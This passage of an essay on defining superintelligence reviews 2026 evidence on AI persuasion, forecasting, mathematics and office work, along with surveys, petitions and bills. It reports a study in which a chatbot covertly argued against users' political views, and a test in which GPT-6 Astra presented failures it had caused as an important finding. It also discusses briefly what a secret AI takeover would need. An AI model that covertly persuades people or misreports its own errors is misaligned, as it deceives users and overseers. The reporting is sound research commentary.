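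The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants had a new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, the researchers found no lasting effect from the AI or the human persuaders.

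Comparisons with mass advertising, like those with individual persuaders, suggest that AI is more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to discuss a topic somebody else picked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

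In one group, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale made from three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

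The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of users still never encountered the subject.

Rarity explains only part of the result. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people the argument never reached, the effect doubled to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly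 more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

This experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is better than people at covert persuasion. It does show that lack of skill was not the main obstacle. A chatbot that could move a vote by 21 points in one sitting moved it by about 1 point when it had to wait for an opening and hide its purpose. A more intelligent chatbot would have had to wait too. It might use each opening better, but Velez and colleagues expect that arguing harder or more often would make it easier to detect.

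In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world. He thinks the gap is informative because persuasion is one of the few tasks without clear right answers where people can compare test results with real-world outcomes. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the studies suggest.

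For arguments about catastrophe, though, a machine might need to win over only a few people who have access to something important and have chosen to talk to it, rather than millions of voters. The large effects come from conversations people chose to have, but neither research team asked anyone to do anything risky.

### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done better than others in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

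The arithmetic of this score explains why Narayanan and Kapoor expected so little headroom. Suppose the available evidence makes an event *p* likely, and a forecaster says *q*. The expected score is:

Expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

Better judgement can reduce only the part that contains *q*. If an event is 70% likely, a perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.21, while one who says 80% expects 0.22. The error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01, and the other 0.21 is the unavoidable error that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But *p* depends on the evidence, so an AI that finds and reads more of it can often move *p* closer to 0 or 1, which makes the unavoidable part smaller.

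AI has caught up quickly in forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best language models 0.017 points behind superforecasters, or about a year of progress, and extrapolated that they would draw level in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published several months before that date, in July 2026, lists several systems that are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

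"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even the tie. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with current AI systems requires a statistical adjustment for the different questions each group answered. A few months before the July results, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059.

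Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects objections from some superforecasters. Many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually do well by luck. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

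Good Judgment has a commercial interest in its superforecasters staying ahead, but other evidence also suggests that AI has not clearly overtaken human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was approaching the accuracy of the users' combined forecast but was still far below the site's professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, casts doubt on several claims that AI has matched people. In one analysis, an AI beat the human crowd by 0.0934 to 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

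On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current market price, which already expresses a probability. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it, so a system could get a very good score by copying the price. Either the markets are close to the best forecast anyone could make, or the test has too few questions to detect a small improvement on them.

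On this evidence, the prediction about forecasting still holds, since AI has matched trained people without meaningfully outperforming them. But chess programs were also about as good as the best humans for a time before surpassing them, so a tie is evidence of a ceiling only if it lasts. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a fairer comparison.

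### Mathematics

AI had much more room to surpass people in mathematics. The manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, which included the faster Fourier transform, contain solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems that people had not solved, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

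A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. If a tester used old unsolved problems to approximate Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, the Riemann hypothesis would be among the best choices.

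This is strong evidence that AI can surpass people in mathematics, but weaker evidence of general ability. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on an enormous number of problems and score each attempt automatically. The problem statement and the existing literature contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to run a ten-year trial, work out what a client wants, or decide which question is worth asking.

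A model that leads in mathematics doesn't always lead elsewhere. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's capabilities index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of the 164 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. These differences are small, and both models are very good at both subjects. Language models are general in a way that chess programs such as Deep Blue weren't, even though their abilities are uneven.

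### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI, the research group behind that index, also tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means they would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing such short outputs that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable was given many examples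 of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

Newer models did no better at reaching the standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index. When the models did research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

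A model can average 82% without succeeding at any task, because the work has to meet every important requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

The result also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out office tasks that machines can already do biases the comparison toward people, much as using a list of open mathematical problems biases it toward machines.

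AI still falls short of paid professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

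### One line for an uneven profile

| Work | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions in a text chat | coached champion debaters | AI ahead, but level at human typing speed |
| Raising small donations in a text chat | professional canvassers | AI raised three times as much |
| Forecasting | superforecasters, as of 2024 | about level |
| Open problems in mathematics | everyone who had tried them | AI ahead on several hundred |
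| Freelance projects | paid professionals | AI as good or better on 15.8% |
| Epoch's own work | Epoch's employees | AI behind on every task |

No single system produced all these results. The persuasion experiments began in 2025 with models that are now old, Cassi's forecaster combines several models, and OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the manuscripts. A single current model's abilities might be less uneven than the table shows, or more uneven.

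Still, it's hard to see what "human level" would mean for a system like this. Neither AI nor people are better at every task, and AI fails at Epoch's. Which is better overall depends on how the tasks are weighted, and people who choose weights for practical reasons will choose different ones. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks that covers chip design, cybersecurity and biology but deliberately omits government and real estate, because it is meant to track the fields where frontier AI will matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first despite being weak at software engineering, so an employer who mainly needs software would rank the models differently.

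The comparison group also matters. Epoch's employees are specialists, and most adults asked to plan an AI experiment would do far worse than 82%. Current models might beat the median adult on nearly every row of the table. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The word "jagged" is useful because it makes clear that one ability can't be inferred from another. Without it, someone who hears that a model has reached "human level" in mathematics may also trust it to notice a faulty experiment.

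### Whether the threshold would come too late

Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by requiring a system to exceed people in "virtually all domains." The drawback is that the domains where AI improves most slowly then determine when a system counts as a superintelligence.

Suppose a system counts as a superintelligence once it greatly exceeds people in 19 of 20 domains. In year 2 it greatly exceeds them in the four that matter most for catastrophe, say hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research, and after that it gains one more domain each year. It meets the definition in year 17, fifteen years after it acquired the abilities that people were worried about. A system can also meet the definition too early. If strategy is the one exception, it qualifies without the ability it would need most in a conflict. Yudkowsky's stricter definition allows no exceptions, which prevents this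 second problem but not the delay.

In some domains, people may already perform close to the best possible level. If election forecasts can't be much better than those of superforecasters, no machine can greatly exceed people at forecasting elections, however intelligent it is. Bostrom's definition allows for a few such domains, because it requires machines to greatly exceed people only in "virtually" all domains. If there are many, a machine could be as good as possible at everything and still never qualify. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem because it also accepts optimal performance.

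It is less clear whether the dangerous abilities will come early. Hacking resembles mathematics in that an attempt either works or doesn't, so a model can practise it and learn from the result. AI is already more persuasive in text than the best people researchers could recruit. AI doesn't need to be able to design a tidy chart before it can develop either ability.

But some of the failures at Epoch are not trivial. A model that mistakes its own error for a discovery, or settles for its first idea, would be badly equipped for the long, secret campaign Bostrom describes, in which nobody checks its work and one unnoticed mistake could expose the plan. If a takeover needs sound judgement over many months, the ability that matters most may be among the last to arrive, and superiority in "virtually all domains" would soon follow. The kind of disaster Sotos has in mind needs only one narrow skill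 and someone willing to use it, so it could come long before any machine qualified as a superintelligence.

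## What changes with the wording in surveys, petitions and laws

Forecasters, campaigners and legislators have to define the threshold before any machine reaches it. Small differences in wording have moved forecasts by decades, and could determine who goes to prison under one proposed law.

### All tasks or all occupations

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts and several university researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The researchers asked 1,714 respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and both excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

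The forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because if an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that does every task better than people also does every occupation better.

Earlier surveys had the same gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, calls the two questions "logically similar", yet the respondents put the automation of all labour 122 years away.

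| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking of a hard case may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or have answered about adoption despite instructions not to.

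A minority who read the question differently could have delayed the 50% date a lot, because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. Suppose 40% of respondents think full automation is centuries away. The average can't reach 50% until the date by which the other 60% are, on average, 83% sure it will have happened. Such a minority delays the 10% date much less, since the others need to be only 17% sure. That fits the results, in which the 10% dates were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

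The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the chance that machines would reach a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second.

| Change to the survey | Effect on the 50% date |
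|---|---|
| Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks | 69 years later |
| Fixing the years instead of the probabilities | 17 years later |
| Asking about all tasks in 2023 instead of 2022 | 13 years earlier |

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations", together with the surrounding questions, had about five times as much effect as a year that included the release of GPT-4.

These surveys asked about "every" task or "all" tasks, rather than "virtually all", and then listed the exceptions. The 2019 survey covered in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) similarly excluded tasks that law or culture reserves for humans. This wording is more exact than Bostrom's definition but also stricter, because a single task that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the milestone.

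Better wording wouldn't have made the forecasts accurate. In 2023, the respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came three years later. Taken together, the forecasts also put the date when machines would beat people at every task at 2047, three years before they would solve such a problem.

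### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more detailed definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as paying a person to do the same work. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise as people get better tools.

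The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% of 75%), so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it suggests that the condition alone makes the experts' date about seven years earlier.

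The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. A note in the same article describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date has to choose between the two standards.

Questions about a panel's future opinion are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics, including titotal, objected to how it handled one such question. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 30% of a panel will later say progress was rapid doesn't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

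Shane Legg's forecast is far earlier. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

| Forecast | Human standard | Breadth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | human workers | every task | 50% by 2047 |
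| AI researchers, 2023 | human workers | every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | at least 90% of non-physical tasks in each relevant job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | the same | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Legg, 2026 | typical person | typical cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |

Within the 2023 survey, the wording and the surrounding questions can explain nearly all of the 69-year gap, because both groups came from the same pool of researchers and answered at the same time. How much the definition contributes to the roughly 23-year gap between Legg and the 2026 experts is harder to determine. A typical person is a much lower standard than a 90th-percentile professional in every office job, and Legg's milestone has no limit on cost. But Legg is one person, who co-founded an AI company and has long expected AGI sooner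 than most researchers do. Nobody has asked the same people for dates under both definitions, which would separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who was asked.

Wording can hide disagreement as well as create it. The researchers of 2023 and the superforecasters of 2026 both gave the date 2047, but the researchers were asked about every task, including physical ones, while the superforecasters were asked about an easier milestone. The superforecasters therefore seem to have been more cautious on this point.

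### A petition with one sentence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its one-sentence demand is a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

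This wording is close to Bostrom's and, like his, doesn't specify by how much a system must outperform humans or across how many tasks. "All humans" could mean every individual or everyone working together. A prohibition set at the level of the best individual would take effect much earlier than one set at the level of humanity as a whole.

Other people described the proposal differently from the start. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which drops the requirement of breadth. A signatory writing in Asia Times called the demand a global ban and not a temporary pause, although the proposal includes conditions for lifting the ban. A reader's comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% of people opposed developing "superhuman AI" before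 it is proven safe. That term could also cover Stockfish, which is superhuman at chess, but few of those people can have wanted to stop it.

The petition's loose wording probably helped it. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who could both oppose a machine far more capable than any human without agreeing on where the threshold lies or who should enforce it.

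Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that any workable version of the ban would look quite different from the sentence people had signed. A law would need to specify which experiments are illegal, who inspects the data centres, and what happens if another country refuses to join. The condition about scientific consensus is a particular problem because scientists would want evidence from systems close to the threshold, so somebody would need permission to build them. If the builder were a government laboratory or an international consortium, the ban would give it a monopoly on the most powerful technology available, which many signatories might not want.

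Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and others replied that rules can specify the harms to prevent and the proof of safety that developers must provide without defining superintelligence. Drug regulators, for example, don't need to define "dangerous drug", because manufacturers must show that each new drug is safe enough before selling it. An AI developer might similarly have to show that its system can't help terrorists make a biological weapon or overthrow a government.

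Tegmark's proposal answers the complaint about definitions well because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a rule still has to specify which systems need a proof, or even someone who writes a spreadsheet would have to provide one. The standard of proof would also have to be much higher than for medicines. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable for a useful drug, but hardly when the danger is that a machine overthrows a government. Ball's objection still holds in part, because Tegmark describes a licensing system, which is quite different from a one-sentence prohibition.

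### Definitions in bills and treaties

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
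- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

"Match" and "most" make the second characteristic closer to AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. The third builds the danger into the definition, so a machine that far surpassed everyone but couldn't modify itself wouldn't qualify. These details would matter a great deal in a ban, but the bill uses the term only in its instructions for a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would help Congress judge whether superintelligence is likely and propose ways of preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. Vague wording does little harm there because nobody can break the law by building a system that meets the definition.

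Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two alternative definitions. A system qualifies as a superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

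The wording based on human performance sets a very low threshold. It requires no margin over humans, doesn't specify which humans, and uses "a broad range", which can be much less than most. Today's best models already match a typical adult at mathematics, programming, translation, forecasting and persuasion. A prosecutor could argue that they are covered, in which case the agency would have to destroy products that hundreds of millions of people use. The sponsors presumably don't intend this, because their bill separately pauses advanced AI until there are rules for deploying it safely.

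ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Because of the word "exceeds", someone who read only the report would think that a system that only matched human ability would still be legal.

The wording about disempowerment is closer to what the sponsors fear, but as with "overwhelming superintelligence", whether an AI fits it depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than overthrowing one, so a model that wrote effective propaganda might qualify.

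MIRI's draft treaty, which accompanied its 2025 book, also defines superintelligence by what it could do. The definition covers any AI whose cognitive abilities are so far beyond the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty's main prohibition is based on the amount of computing instead.

| Text | Human standard | Margin | Breadth | Purpose |
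|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | all humans | significant | essentially all cognitive tasks | calls for a ban |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | human performance | none | most domains or tasks, plus autonomy and risky self-modification | study and advice |
| Sanders-Casar bill, on performance | human performance | none | a broad range of domains or tasks | ban with prison sentences |
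| Sanders-Casar bill, on disempowerment | humanity, including the US government | enough to disempower it | not specified | ban with prison sentences |
| MIRI's draft treaty | humanity | enough to destroy it | not specified | explains the purpose of limits on computing |

The Sanders-Casar bill's prospects have improved since September, when the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him.

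### Training compute as a substitute

The duties in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill apply to any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, regardless of what it can do. The developer must take part in the testing programme and, on request, hand over the code, the training data and the model itself. Anyone who deploys such a system without complying faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one hundredth of the bill's threshold.

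A limit on computing has a practical advantage over every definition based on ability, because a developer can calculate before a training run whether it will cross the limit. Inspectors can also look for the chips and electricity the run needs.

But computing is an imperfect guide to ability. A very large model trained only to predict the weather could exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations without being dangerous. And developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, matching a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take a tenth of that in just over three years, and the law won't cover the new system. The law also doesn't count the computing a system uses after training, so Karnofsky's army of human-level copies would be regulated no more heavily than a single copy of the same model.

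The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it by joint resolution before it takes effect. That protects companies from a secretary who wants to regulate everything, but it could also leave the number out of date for years. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) nevertheless supports the bill and finds only "a handful of small issues" in it.

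The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The EU therefore gets most of the convenience of a numerical threshold and can correct obvious mistakes, provided that the Commission has the staff to notice them.

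### Dangerous capabilities and a regulator's judgement

Drafters can also name the abilities that worry them. A June 2026 executive order directed three US departments to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The agency in the Sanders-Casar bill would look for abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

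A system could be dangerous long before it surpasses people at virtually everything, and testing for specific abilities, such as hacking, lets a regulator act before then. But a list of abilities covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and a test can miss an ability that appears only with better tools or instructions. When the test is classified, outsiders also can't check whether it measures the right thing.

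Naming a danger doesn't guarantee a precise definition either. In the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions or operates beyond the scope they intended. A chatbot that replies in English after its operator tells it to use French meets this definition. Such breadth is tolerable in the bill, where the definition only guides what the programme measures, but a law that required any system to be shut down after a loss of control would apply to almost every system.

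A third possibility is to let a regulator decide. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

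A regulator can consider a particular system's abilities, safeguards and intended users together, which no formula does. But an official still has to decide what "dangerous" means in each case, and a company may not know the answer until it has spent a billion dollars on training. The official may also be under pressure from a president who wants faster progress, or may hope to work for one of the companies later. Requiring published reasons and allowing appeals would help with both problems, but would slow decisions down.

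### The word changes its meaning

While legislators were trying to define "superintelligence", companies were using the word for products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that the company would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that knows its users well and helps them pursue their goals. Microsoft has used "humanist superintelligence" for AI that serves people and stays under their control. Neither use of the word requires a system to surpass people at virtually everything, and an assistant could be very helpful without doing so.

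Meta also uses "superintelligence" in its older sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". No scale of general intelligence has a unit that anyone could multiply by a thousand, so "1000x" is no more exact than "greatly exceeds".

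The US government then gave the word its broadest meaning so far. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A few days earlier, Croxton (2026) had noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president was taking over "an existing term of art".

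The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Under that definition, spam filters and Deep Blue both count as Super Intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, so the order changes the name without changing which technologies the law covers. That may be temporary, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), by Inside the Suits, calculates the deadline as 28 November.

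Compliance has been uneven. Giella found a State Department page that describes a project as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that are close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or have reached it.

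The order makes the word more ambiguous, not more vague, because "Super Intelligence" in a federal document now means something different from "superintelligence" in a petition. A careful reader can usually tell which is meant, but people may apply a conclusion about one sense to the other. A voter who has read that federal agencies use Super Intelligence every day could reasonably think that a ban on superintelligence comes too late, or that it would close the weather service.

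### Whether the law needs a sharp line

A law can be useful without an exact threshold. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, though no statute spells out what that means for every speed, road and kind of weather. American competition law has banned agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890, and people go to prison for breaking it. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this wording was too vague for a criminal law. Over the following decades, judges established that some practices, such as fixing prices with a competitor, are always illegal, and that the legality of others depends on their effects.

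These standards work partly because the same situations keep recurring. Millions of people drive, so jurors know roughly what careful driving looks like, and courts can compare a new accident with thousands of earlier ones. If a court sets the standard slightly wrong, the victim can still receive compensation and the next judge can adjust the standard. Courts have no earlier cases of superintelligence to compare, and if the catastrophe that people fear happened, there might be no court left to correct the mistake.

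American courts also require criminal laws to give people fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. The judges objected that the clause made courts imagine the ordinary case of a crime and guess how risky it would be. They said they did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A ban on AI that could disempower humanity might have the same problem as the clause in *Johnson*, because a court would have to imagine a conflict that hasn't happened.

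A vague standard is less of a problem for licensing, since a company can ask the regulator about a particular system before building or releasing it. The regulator's early decisions would then help clarify the standard, as accidents and lawsuits have done for "reasonable care". A vague ban can also work if its threshold is well above anything people now use, because companies can stay well below it without knowing exactly where it is. The Statement's "significantly outperform all humans" sets a threshold high enough for this, but "match or exceed" across "a broad range" does not, because the best products on sale may already meet that standard.
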